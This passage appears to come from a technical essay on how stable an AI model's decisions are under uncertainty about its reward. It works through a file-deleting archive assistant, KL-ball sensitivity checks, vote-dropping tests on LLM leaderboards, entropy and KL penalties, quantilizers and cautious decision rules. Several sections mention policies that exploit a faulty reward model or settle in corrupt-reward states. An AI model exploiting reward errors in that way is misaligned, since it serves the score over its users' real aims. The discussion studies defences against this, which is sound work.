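Watson and Holmes recommend plotting the distribution of losses for each option before any formal analysis. One plot shows the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes, known as the *conditional value at risk*. At q = 1 this is the expected loss, and as q falls, the average covers only the worse outcomes. The value of q at which the chosen option stops being best indicates how close the decision is.

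In the archive with cold storage, Delete is the best policy at p = 0.7. Its expected score is 4, while storage scores 2 under both hypotheses. Over the worst 75% of outcomes, Delete's average score falls to 2, the same as storage. At p = 0.61, the two are equal over the worst 97.5% of outcomes, so averaging over a slightly smaller share of the worst outcomes would make storage the better choice.

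A second plot shows how much of the expected loss comes from the worst outcomes. Watson and Holmes applied it to schedules for breast cancer screening, using a model of how the disease develops. The loss combined a small penalty for each screen with a much larger one for cancer that screening failed to catch early. Roughly the worst 10% of outcomes drove the expected losses, so the ranking of the schedules depended heavily on how well the model described a minority of patients. Someone has to interpret these plots, and they can only show bad outcomes that the samples include.

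### The smallest shift that reverses the ranking

Watson and Holmes also identify the worst belief in a KL ball around the posterior, the one that gives an option its highest expected loss. If C is the largest divergence the ball allows and L(R) is the option's loss under reward function R, the solution is

π_λ(R) = π(R | x) exp(λL(R)) / Z

where π(R | x) is the posterior and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reweighting is exponential, so the worst outcomes gain the most probability. The number λ is zero when C is zero and grows with C.

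The proof rests on one identity. For any distribution π,

λE_π[L] − KL(π, posterior) = log Z − KL(π, π_λ)

The left side increases with expected loss and decreases with distance from the posterior. Since log Z does not depend on π, the right side is greatest when KL(π, π_λ) is zero, that is, when π = π_λ.

To find when a ranking reverses, the system takes the chosen policy's loss minus its rival's under each reward function R, which is −D(R). It reweights its belief in each R by exp(−λD(R)) and raises λ until the two policies have equal expected value. The divergence at that point is −log Z, where Z is the posterior average of exp(−λD). The same λ minimizes Z, so the system can find it by minimizing Z. It repeats this for each rival and reports the smallest divergence.

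In the archive, the reweighting divides the odds on H1 by exp(40λ), and the ranking reverses when the odds reach 1:

| Belief p | Odds on H1 | λ at reversal | Reweighted belief | Smallest reversing ball, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.0010 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.0212 | 0.5 | 0.087 |

The belief is 20 times further from the boundary at p = 0.7 than at p = 0.51, but the ball is more than 400 times larger because divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. For close decisions, C is approximately (margin/spread)²/2, so the ratio of margin to spread already contains most of the information in C.

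Comparing each policy's worst case does not find the reversal, because the two worst cases come from different beliefs. Delete does worst when p is low, and Keep does worst when p is high. At p = 0.7, Delete has the better worst case until the ball is large enough to include certainty in H2, after which the two policies tie.

Whether a decision looks close can depend on the check used. In a fictitious vaccination decision that Watson and Holmes analysed, the status quo had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccinating, but a wider spread of losses. Even within a very small ball, vaccination had the better worst case, but under random reweighting the status quo remained the more likely choice even at small values of α. The worst-case check moves probability only towards bad outcomes, whereas random weights can also move it towards good ones.

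Ball sizes are also hard to compare between problems. In the screening example, a ball of about 0.08 corresponded to reassigning 5% of the probability, while in the archive a ball of 0.087 moves 20 percentage points. Calculations from samples become unreliable for large balls because a few samples end up with nearly all the weight. Watson and Holmes suggest making the ball no larger than the size at which 1% of the samples hold 99% of the weight.

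Robert and Rousseau add that with a lot of data, a ball of fixed size contains only beliefs very close to the posterior, so a decision can look robust even when the model is badly wrong. In the earlier example of an owner who decides file by file, the odds on one hypothesis are usually at least 256 to 1 after 100 files. The size of the reversing ball is then at least 2.1, which is 24 times its size at p = 0.7, even though chance determined which hypothesis won.

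### Listing the policies that could be best

An agent may hold a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one, and list every policy that is best under at least one distribution in the set. If the list contains only one policy, no distribution in the set changes the decision. Watson and Holmes apply the same idea to KL balls and call an option locally inadmissible if no distribution in the ball makes it optimal.

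With a 10% contamination of the prior, the archive assistant's posterior for H1 ranged from 0.551 to 0.647. If its only options are Delete and Keep, the list of actions that are optimal somewhere in that range contains only Delete. If cold storage is also available, the list contains both Store and Delete, because the boundary between them is at 0.6.

Checking only the extreme beliefs can miss a policy. If p could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, the assistant would choose Keep at one end and Delete at the other, but Store is best between 0.4 and 0.6. To find every policy that is optimal for some belief in the set, the system can solve a linear programme for each candidate. The programme finds the belief in the set at which that policy does best compared with its strongest rival, and the system adds the policy to the list if it at least ties there.

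How informative the result is depends on the width of the credal set. A very wide set puts almost every sensible policy on the list, while a narrow one may leave out the belief that matters. Equivalent policies, such as different deletion orders, also lengthen the list unless the system groups them first.

### How fast the margin changes with the prior

*Local sensitivity* measures the effect of a very small change to the prior, without searching a whole neighbourhood. Ruggeri and Wasserman (1993) studied the derivative of a posterior average with respect to the prior, and Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, give the formula. Applied to the margin, with a small share ε of the prior moved to a single reward function R, it becomes

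rate of change = (ℓ(R)/m) × (D(R) − M)

where ℓ(R) is the likelihood of the evidence under R and m is its average under the prior. As with the flip radius, the likelihood and the stakes together determine how much a hypothesis matters.

In the earlier example with likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.04, the posterior for H1 was 0.6 and the margin was 4. Moving prior probability to H2 changes the margin at a rate of 0.8 × (−24), or −19.2. If that rate stayed constant, the margin would reach zero at ε = 0.208, close to the exact flip radius of 0.2. For H3, the hypothesis that the owner wants the files passed to a colleague, the rate is −432, which gives an estimate of 0.009 against an exact radius of 0.011.

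The straight-line estimate becomes misleading at larger ε. At ε = 0.1, it gives H3 a margin of −39, but the correct value is −12, and no margin in this problem can be below −20.

Moreno and colleagues note that the size of such a derivative is hard to interpret by itself, so they use derivatives to compare parts of the prior. In their example, an unknown number has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and the analyst wants the probability that the number is zero or less. They divided the prior into a middle section with half the probability and two tails with a quarter each, then let 20% of the prior within each section change shape. After an observation of 1, the derivatives were 0.17 for the left tail, 0.87 for the middle and 0.30 for the right tail. The middle section also accounted for nearly all of the full range of answers, which was 0.14 wide. When they fixed the probability on each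 side of zero within the middle section, the range shrank to 0.08. A designer could use derivatives this way to decide which prior probabilities deserve more thought.

These measures have a serious problem with large data sets. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, proved that several of them grow without limit in proportion to n^(k/2), where n is the number of observations and k the number of unknown parameters, if the class of priors allows changes in every direction. With ten unknown reward weights, doubling the data would multiply the measure by 32, even if the decision had become safer. Restricting the class of priors helps, but Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, found that the restriction must tighten as the number of parameters increases, and that the result depends heavily on how one measures the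 size of a change to the prior.

The calculation need not require much computing power. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) describes local diagnostics that are simple to compute from Markov chain Monte Carlo samples, including one for conflict between the prior and the data.

### Removing a little of the evidence

A system can also calculate how many observations it would have to remove to change its decision. Suppose the archive assistant has watched the owner delete 5,100 files and keep 4,900. With α = 0.5 in the softmax rule, each deletion multiplies the odds on H1 by about 2.7, so the assistant is practically certain of H1. It would favour H2 if 201 of the deletions, or 2% of the record, were removed. If the owner continued to delete 51% of files, the share it would have to remove would stay near 2% however long it watched.

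Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that checking every way to remove four observations out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second each. Their method instead gives each observation a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result would change if that weight fell. It sorts the observations by this rate, adds up the largest effects until they predict a reversal, and removes those observations. It then repeats the analysis once without them. If the result reverses, the system has shown that removing this many observations is enough to reverse it.

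Broderick and colleagues tested the method on published economics studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of the 16,500 observations changed the sign of the average effect on household profit. Other results survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. Broderick and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to a signal that is weak relative to the noise. It can occur even when the model is correct, there are no extreme outliers, and standard errors are small, and it does not disappear as the dataset grows.

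### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to human preference data in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. The researchers looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They also tested related sites and MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions.

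| Data | Judge | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

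Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped its top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a far lower-ranked one. When shown the answers, GPT-5.1 judged that most users would have preferred the one that lost.

Removing votes at random had much less effect, so the figure of two votes is a worst case. Removing a random 1% of the human votes, or about 575, left the top model on Chatbot Arena unchanged in 77 of 100 trials and never changed the leader in the other data sets. When rankings were based on confidence intervals, removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

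The main cause was a narrow gap between the top models. When Huang and colleagues removed every comparison involving the second-placed model, it took 38 votes to change the leader. They attribute MT-bench's greater stability to its expert judges and carefully chosen questions, but it also compared only six models, so its top models may have been further apart.

A near-tie between two versions of GPT-4 is mostly harmless for someone choosing a model, because either would serve almost equally well on average. The votes date from an earlier generation of models, so the results don't describe current leaderboards. They still show how to find the comparisons a learned ranking depends on, so that a person can inspect them.

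The check took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It is harder to apply to a neural reward model, because confirming each result requires another training run. It can also miss sensitive rankings, because a group of votes may have a large joint effect even when each one seems unimportant.

### Errors that every sample shares

Agreement between samples or models is reassuring only if their errors are independent, and the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained made some of the same errors. Suppose ten copies of the archive assistant all overlook that the owner had no permission to delete several files, and all conclude that the owner wants old files kept. Their disagreement is zero, the margin is large compared with its spread, and removing one or two observations doesn't change the result.

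Reweighting the samples can't show the effect of an unsampled hypothesis such as H3 either. The derivative can, but only if someone thinks to include H3 in the calculation.

### Reporting the stakes beside the margin

Even when the hypotheses are adequate, these checks don't show how much a wrong choice would cost. Here are four versions of the archive decision, all with Delete as the chosen policy:

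| Decision | Margin | Margin ÷ spread | Samples that disagree | Smallest reversing ball | Loss if H2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.51, scores of ±10 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 49% | 0.0002 | 20 |
| p = 0.51, scores of ±0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 49% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| p = 0.7, scores of ±10 | 8 | 0.44 | 30% | 0.087 | 20 |
| p = 0.9, wrongful deletion worth −100 | 7 | 0.18 | 10% | 0.014 | 110 |

The first two decisions get the same result on every unitless check, although a mistake is a thousand times worse in one than in the other. The margin has units, but it can be small either because the options differ slightly under every hypothesis or because a large gain and a large loss nearly cancel. The last decision has almost the same margin as the one above it and the least disagreement of all, but the largest possible loss.

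The choice of screening schedule is an example of a harmless close decision. Small changes to the model changed which schedule was best, and with enough random reweighting the sixth-ranked schedule was most often the best. But similar schedules had very similar expected losses, so Watson and Holmes describe the problem as robust in its losses but not in its decision. A system that reported only how easily the ranking changed would raise an alarm about this choice. If it also reported how much worse the chosen schedule could be than the others under each plausible version of the model, a doctor could see whether the choice mattered.

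## Does randomising or softening the policy help?

An agent that randomises can respond to a small change in belief with a small change in its action probabilities, which removes the jump at the decision boundary. But randomising can lower the reward the agent expects, because under its own belief no mixture of policies is better than the best single one. The benefit depends on how the agent randomises and on what is wrong with its belief.

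### The entropy bonus

*Entropy regularisation* pays the agent for being unpredictable. In Xu's version, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

R(s, a) + α H(π(· | s))

where H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice in state s. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes every action equally often. The number α is the *temperature*. The best policy for this objective is a softmax:

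π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here Q includes future entropy bonuses as well as rewards, and α divides the values, so a high α means a more random agent. When the same rule modelled a fallible human earlier, α multiplied the values, so a high α meant a precise expert.

In the archive, Delete is better than Keep by 40p − 20. If x is the probability of Delete, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

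log(x/(1 − x)) = (40p − 20)/α

| Temperature | Chance of Delete at p = 0.49 | Chance of Delete at p = 0.51 | Value given up at p = 0.51 | Value given up at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximising) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

The softmax policy gives up value equal to the margin multiplied by the chance of taking the worse action. At temperature 1, this loss is at most 0.28 points at any belief, because the assistant rarely takes the worse action when the margin is large. With n actions, the loss on a single choice is at most α log n. The softmax policy maximises reward plus bonus, so the reward it loses can't exceed the bonus it gains.

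Xu adds two drawbacks that are not in the table. A softened language model may give blander, less decisive answers, and it may produce slightly wrong or invented content more often if the reward model scores such content almost as highly as accurate content.

### Continuous but steep

Xu proves that if two reward functions differ by at most δ for any state and action, the softmax policies for them differ in each state by at most

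δ / (2α(1 − γ))

in total variation distance. The proof resembles the one for ordinary action values. The soft values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the smoothed maximum in their definition never changes by more than its inputs do. Turning values into probabilities then multiplies the change by at most 1/(2α).

For a single choice, γ is zero. Moving p from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mean reward of each action by 0.4. At temperature 1, the policy can therefore change by at most 0.2 in total variation, and it changes by 0.197. At temperature 0.1 the limit is 2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

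A long horizon makes the policy much more sensitive. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the factor is 500, so a change of 0.002 in the reward could replace the policy completely. Armstrong's left-or-right robot can come close to this bound. Suppose it must commit to one end forever, and its belief in the left-hand reward rises from 0.4995 to 0.5005. The mean reward per turn changes by only 0.001 at each end, but the long horizon multiplies this by 100, which creates a noticeable gap in value between the ends. The chance of going left rises from about 27% to 73%, a change of 46 percentage points, compared with the 50 that the bound allows.

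The bound also covers only one state at a time. If the probabilities change by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the chance that the agent's behaviour differs at least once can reach 63%.

Temperature has the same units as reward, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. A designer can't call a temperature of 1 high or low without knowing the scale of the reward.

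### A penalty for leaving the base model

Developers of language models more often use a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a starting model, or *base model*. The usual reason, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into an entropy bonus and a pull towards actions that the base model favours. If the base model chooses every action equally often, only the entropy bonus affects the policy.

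Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker. For example, when many deletion orders are equally good, the assistant mostly keeps to the base model's usual behaviour instead of following tiny errors in the learned scores.

The base model's habits also affect choices that matter. Suppose it keeps old files nine times out of ten. The log-odds of Delete are then (40p − 20)/β − log 9, so the belief p at which the assistant is equally likely to delete or keep rises from 0.5 to 0.505 at β = 0.1, 0.555 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 5. At β = 10, an assistant that is certain the owner wants the files gone deletes them only 45% of the time.

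This bias can be useful if the designer chooses the base model for its caution. At β = 6.3 the crossing point is about 0.85, which is the right threshold if a wrongful deletion is worth −100 and the scores don't include that. But the policy also inherits the base model's gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability however high its reward. A base model that is merely overconfident also causes problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held a base policy's average actions fixed while reducing its randomness. As the randomness approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable.

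The penalised policy has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) shows that it is a real Bayesian update only if the rewards are tied to log ratios of evidence in a single probability model. The archive scores don't meet this condition because they measure gains and losses. So when an assistant deletes with probability 0.98 at p = 0.51, its belief that deletion is right is still 51%.

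With a weak penalty, a policy changes almost as abruptly as with none. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a language model trained with an unreliable checker, where J is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Without a penalty, training eliminates wrong answers if J is above zero and right answers if J is below zero, so the outcome reverses when J crosses zero. A KL penalty makes this change gradual, but if the penalty's weight β is very small, the change is still almost as sudden, as with the 51–49 split in people's preferences.

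A small β can also narrow the policy when a network can't represent the ideal one exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the trade-off for pass-or-fail rewards. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in passing answers offsets ten extra units of KL divergence from the base model. A policy could diverge that far by keeping only a set of answers that holds 1/22,000 of the base model's probability.

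### Sampling from the better actions

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports her main guarantee, that the expected cost is at most 1/q times the cost of following the base distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. This holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

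A KL penalty has no such cap. Suppose a faulty reward model scores one bizarre answer 20 points above all the others, and the base model gives that answer one time in a million. At β = 1 the penalised policy gives it 99.8% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives it at most once in 10,000.

However, quantilizers do not remove the flip. Suppose the base distribution comes from the records of an archivist who has deleted every number of files from 0 to 1,000 equally often. With q = 0.1, the assistant deletes about 900 or more files at p = 0.51 and about 100 or fewer at p = 0.49, because the ranking of the options reverses at p = 0.5. A quantilizer protects against actions that people rarely take, but this archivist deletes very many or very few files as often as any other number.

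The guarantee also depends on how often the agent quantilizes. If it picks from the top tenth separately for each of three files, and only one combination of choices is harmful, that combination can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it instead quantilizes over whole plans, the combination can become at most ten times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness, along with situations where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

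*when to use quantilization* argues that the method is best for tasks in which an action may be much worse than it looks but not much better, and in which the base distribution rarely causes hidden harm. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent chooses at random among states with an observed reward of at least δ. If a tenth of these states are corrupt and have a true reward of zero, the agent's true reward still averages at least 0.9δ, whereas a maximiser might settle in a corrupt state and get zero.

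### Matching the belief

An agent that uses *probability matching*, as in Thompson sampling, takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. The archive assistant would delete with probability 0.49 at p = 0.49 and 0.51 at p = 0.51. For any number of candidates, the policy changes by no more than the belief does, so it has no steep region. There is also no temperature to set.

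Probability matching loses more expected value than a moderate softmax. At p = 0.7 the assistant loses 2.4 of the 4 points it could expect, because it keeps the files 30% of the time. Its deletion rate also doesn't depend on the stakes. If a wrongful deletion is worth −100 and p is 0.6, the assistant still deletes 60% of the time, for an expected value of −21, when keeping the files would be worth −2.

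Some training methods aim for a similar result in language models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the objective, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the objective's effect. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 would then occur 51% and 49% of the time.

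### What the agent gets for its money

Suppose the assistant's belief is 0.51 but the correct one may be 0.49. If the assistant maximises, it loses 0.4 points when its belief is on the wrong side of the boundary and nothing otherwise. If it randomises at temperature 1, it loses 0.24 on the wrong side and 0.16 on the right side. Randomising therefore lowers the average loss only if the assistant is on the wrong side more than half the time, and in that case reversing the maximiser's choices would lower it further.

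Randomising helps against someone who knows what the owner wants. The rival described earlier raises the assistant's belief from 0.49 to 0.51 only when the owner wants the files kept. A maximiser is then wrong every time and scores −10. At temperature 1 the assistant is wrong 60% of the time and scores −2, and at temperature 10 it scores −0.2. A small amount of randomness gives little protection, since the assistant still scores −9.6 at temperature 0.1.

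### One outcome per run

Under a softened policy, the probability of each action changes smoothly with belief, but the owner's files are still either there or gone. At temperature 1, two assistants with the same belief of 0.51 do different things 48% of the time. By that measure, the softened assistant is less predictable than a maximiser, which would do the same thing every time it held that belief.

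A designer can fix part of this by having the assistant reuse one random draw. The assistant draws a number between 0 and 1 once, then deletes whenever that number is below the current probability of Delete. A shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.51 then changes its action only 20% of the time.

When there are many copies of an assistant, it is better for each to draw its action separately. Suppose 1,000 assistants serve owners who all want the same thing. At p = 0.51, maximisers make either 1,000 mistakes or none, depending on what the owners want, while assistants at temperature 1 make about 600 or about 400. If the archives hold duplicates of the same records, separate draws make it almost certain that some duplicates survive. Separate draws don't help the owner of a single irreplaceable archive, who still faces a 60% chance of deletion on a belief of 51%. A compromise such as cold storage would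 serve that owner better than a random choice.

### Plans that fall apart

Randomising at every step can give a worse result than following either plan throughout. Suppose a record has ten parts, and the owner wants either all of it or none of it. An assistant that deletes each part independently with probability 0.4 keeps the whole record 0.6% of the time and deletes all of it 0.01% of the time. It almost always leaves a fragment, which is useless whichever the owner wants.

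The entropy bonus can reward indecision. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step collects bonuses totalling 6.9 points. If reaching either end of a corridor earns one point and ends the task, the agent scores higher by wandering in the middle than by going to either end.

The remedy is to choose a whole plan at random and then follow it. Language models can do this without a separate planning step, because each token depends on those before it. If a model is equally likely to give two coherent answers, its first few tokens may settle which one it gives, and the later tokens then continue that answer. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that randomise independently at each step. It also applies to an assistant that makes a series of separate decisions without remembering the earlier ones.

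### Confident mistakes

Softening the policy mainly changes decisions near a boundary, where a small error in belief does little harm. An assistant that is almost certain of the wrong hypothesis has a margin of nearly 20. At temperature 1 it takes the other action about twice in a billion decisions, so it behaves almost exactly like a maximiser. A temperature high enough to change this would also make the assistant choose wrongly more often when its belief is correct.

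Penalising the policy for moving away from a base model helps more in this situation, because it limits how far a mistaken reward can move the policy, but it is no substitute for a better reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a language model against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that a KL penalty, combined with other stabilising techniques, extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these techniques and gave comparable or slightly better results than with them.

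### Penalty strength in training runs

Other recent experiments suggest that the useful range of penalties is narrow and differs between tasks. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on tokens about which the model was already fairly certain. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, were 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself, while the heavier penalty slowed learning. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics chips, also tried a weight of 0.001, but the reward stopped improving. The paper stabilised training by limiting the size of each gradient instead.

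Stronger penalties have limits because the usual KL divergence penalises a policy heavily for giving answers that the base model rarely gives, but only lightly for dropping answers that the base model often gives. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds a penalty of only 0.69β. At β = 0.001, always giving the better answer beats giving both equally often once the difference in their rewards exceeds about 0.0014. *ARMOR* (2026) found that models trained with standard penalties discarded useful lines of reasoning, and that raising β to 1.0 penalised improvements as much as other departures from the base model. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compared ways of dividing the reward among an answer's tokens and found that a tighter KL constraint reduced drift for all of them, but some remained less stable than others.

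These runs test whether training stays stable under one reward. A test of Xu's bound would need to change the reward by a known amount at several temperatures, and none of the runs did this. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic validation.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured how a small disturbance affects a system that always takes the highest-scoring option. They compressed reward models to 4-bit precision and had each version choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. Across six combinations of model and compression method, the chosen solution changed on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, but the final answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6%, so most changes were between solutions that reached the same answer. In separate pairwise tests, reversals in ranking were concentrated where the original margin was small compared with the noise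 from compression. Sampling among the 64 solutions by softmax would have made the choice probabilities steadier, but it would also have picked different solutions on repeated runs of an unchanged reward model, and some of those would have been wrong.

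## Do cautious decision rules remove the flip?

Cautious decision rules usually move the flip to a different belief. A few replace it with a gradual change, but only if the agent is allowed to randomise. All of these rules are motivated by doubt about the agent's belief. The agent either considers a set of beliefs, called a credal set, or gives extra weight to the worst outcomes its single belief allows, and then picks the policy that does best by that standard.

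### The best worst case

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments gave economists a reason to study cautious decision rules. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when offered $100 for a red ball, and also when offered $100 for a blue one. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices.

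In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a theory that does. The decision maker finds each option's lowest expected value across a credal set, Γ, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Statisticians call this rule *Γ-maximin*. If the second urn could hold any mix of colours, a bet on it has no chance of winning in the worst case, whichever colour pays. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by this rule. One of these axioms, *uncertainty aversion*, holds that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. This axiom is central to decision theory, according to *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility* (2025).

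For an ε-contamination class, the rule has a simple form:

lowest expected value = (1 − ε) × expected value + ε × worst value

Every belief in the class gives the base belief a weight of 1 − ε, so the beliefs differ only in how they distribute the remaining ε. A policy does worst when all of that ε falls on the hypothesis under which it scores lowest. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, derived the same formula from axioms. They were describing a person who is nearly certain of one set of probabilities but fears there is a chance of ε that it is completely wrong.

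In the archive, let ε be 0.05, and let the assistant's current belief, to which it applies, be p = 0.51. Suppose also that cold storage is now slightly harmful, worth −0.2 under both hypotheses.

| Policy | Expected value | Worst value | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.2 | −10 | −0.31 |
| Keep | −0.2 | −10 | −0.69 |
| Store | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The cautious assistant stores the files. An assistant that maximises expected value would never do so, because it rejects storage whenever storage is worth less than zero. Storage has an expected value 0.4 lower than deletion, but its worst possible score is −0.2 rather than −10.

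With ε = 0.05, the assistant stores the files at beliefs between 0.484 and 0.516, but its policy still flips at both ends of that range. Each flip changes the score by about 10 under each hypothesis, half as much as the old one. The policy also flips as ε varies. At p = 0.51, Delete scores 0.2 − 10.2ε, which is better than storage whenever ε is below about 0.039, so an assistant with ε = 0.03 deletes the files. A designer who can't tell whether the belief should be 0.49 or 0.51 is unlikely to know whether ε should be 0.03 or 0.05.

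*Worst-case expected utility* describes a similar kind of caution. The decision maker adds one unforeseen event, in which every option has its own worst result, and then maximises expected value as usual. In the archive example, this adds a third hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 and scores of −10, −10 and −0.2. The enlarged problem still has an upper envelope, so the policy still flips where two lines cross on it.

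### Regret, tail risk and the status quo

Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best available policy is smallest. Deleting the files scores 20 points less than keeping them if H2 is true, and 20 points more if H1 is true. Storage falls 10.2 points short of the best policy in both cases, so an assistant that uses this rule and ignores the probabilities would choose storage.

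With a credal set, the agent can measure regret against someone who knows the true reward function or against someone who knows only the correct probabilities. The second comparison is less demanding, because a person who knows that p is 0.49 still has to guess the reward function. The choice of comparison can change the decision, as the table below shows.

A tail-risk rule uses the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes. This is also a worst-case expectation, the lowest expected value over all beliefs that give no hypothesis more than 1/q times its current probability. A hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero in all of these beliefs, so the rule does not protect against a reward function that the designer left out.

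Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a rule by which the decision maker accepts an alternative only if it is better than the status quo under every belief in the set. In the archive with ε = 0.05, the probability of H1 ranges from 0.4845 to 0.5345. No policy beats another across that whole range, so the files stay where they are.

| Rule | Delete | Keep | Store | Choice at p = 0.51 | Policy changes at |
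|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Delete | 0.50 |
| Worst-case expectation | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.2 | Store | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| Worst-case regret, true reward known | 10.31 | 10.69 | 10.2 | Store | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| Worst-case regret, probabilities known | 0.62 | 1.38 | 0.89 | Delete | 0.495 and 0.505 |
| Average of the worst 95% | −0.32 | −0.74 | −0.2 | Store | 0.48 and 0.52 |
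| Status quo | – | – | – | Keep | 0.53 |

(Lower is better in the two regret rows.) The status quo rule chooses Keep, which most of the other rules rank last. That choice depends on the default. If the archive were due for an automatic purge, deletion would be the status quo, and the rule would let the purge go ahead at p = 0.51.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues show in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2009) that Γ-maximin and the status quo rule can work from the same credal set. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, which requires every belief in the set to support it. A choice is subjectively rational if others can't convince the decision maker that it is wrong, and for this standard they use the worst-case expectation. They compare the first standard to criminal law, where a court that cannot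 establish guilt defaults to "not guilty". Civil courts have no obvious default and must still decide for one side.

The status quo rule does prevent repeated reversals if the status quo is whatever plan the assistant is already following. The assistant then switches to Delete only above p = 0.526 and back to Keep only below 0.474, so a belief that wavers between 0.49 and 0.51 never changes the plan. A one-point penalty for each switch would have much the same effect. Under the status quo rule, though, two assistants with identical beliefs may do opposite things because they started with different plans.

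Minimax regret has its own drawback, because adding an option that the agent rejects can change its choice. Suppose the assistant ignores the probabilities and could also wipe the backups, for +30 under H1 and −40 under H2. Wiping them has a worst-case regret of 50, so the assistant rejects that option. But the best possible score under H1 is now 30, which raises the worst-case regret of storage to 30.2. The worst-case regret of deletion remains 20, so the assistant now deletes the files instead of storing them.

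### What randomising changes

The cautious assistant chooses storage only because it has to pick one action. If it may toss a fair coin between Delete and Keep, its average score is zero under both H1 and H2. Its worst-case expectation is then zero at every belief, which is higher than storage's −0.2.

This hedge does not remove the jump either. With ε = 0.05, the fair coin is best at beliefs between 0.474 and 0.526, and at every belief either the coin or a definite choice is at least as good as any other mixture. At 0.526 the chance of deletion jumps from one half to one.

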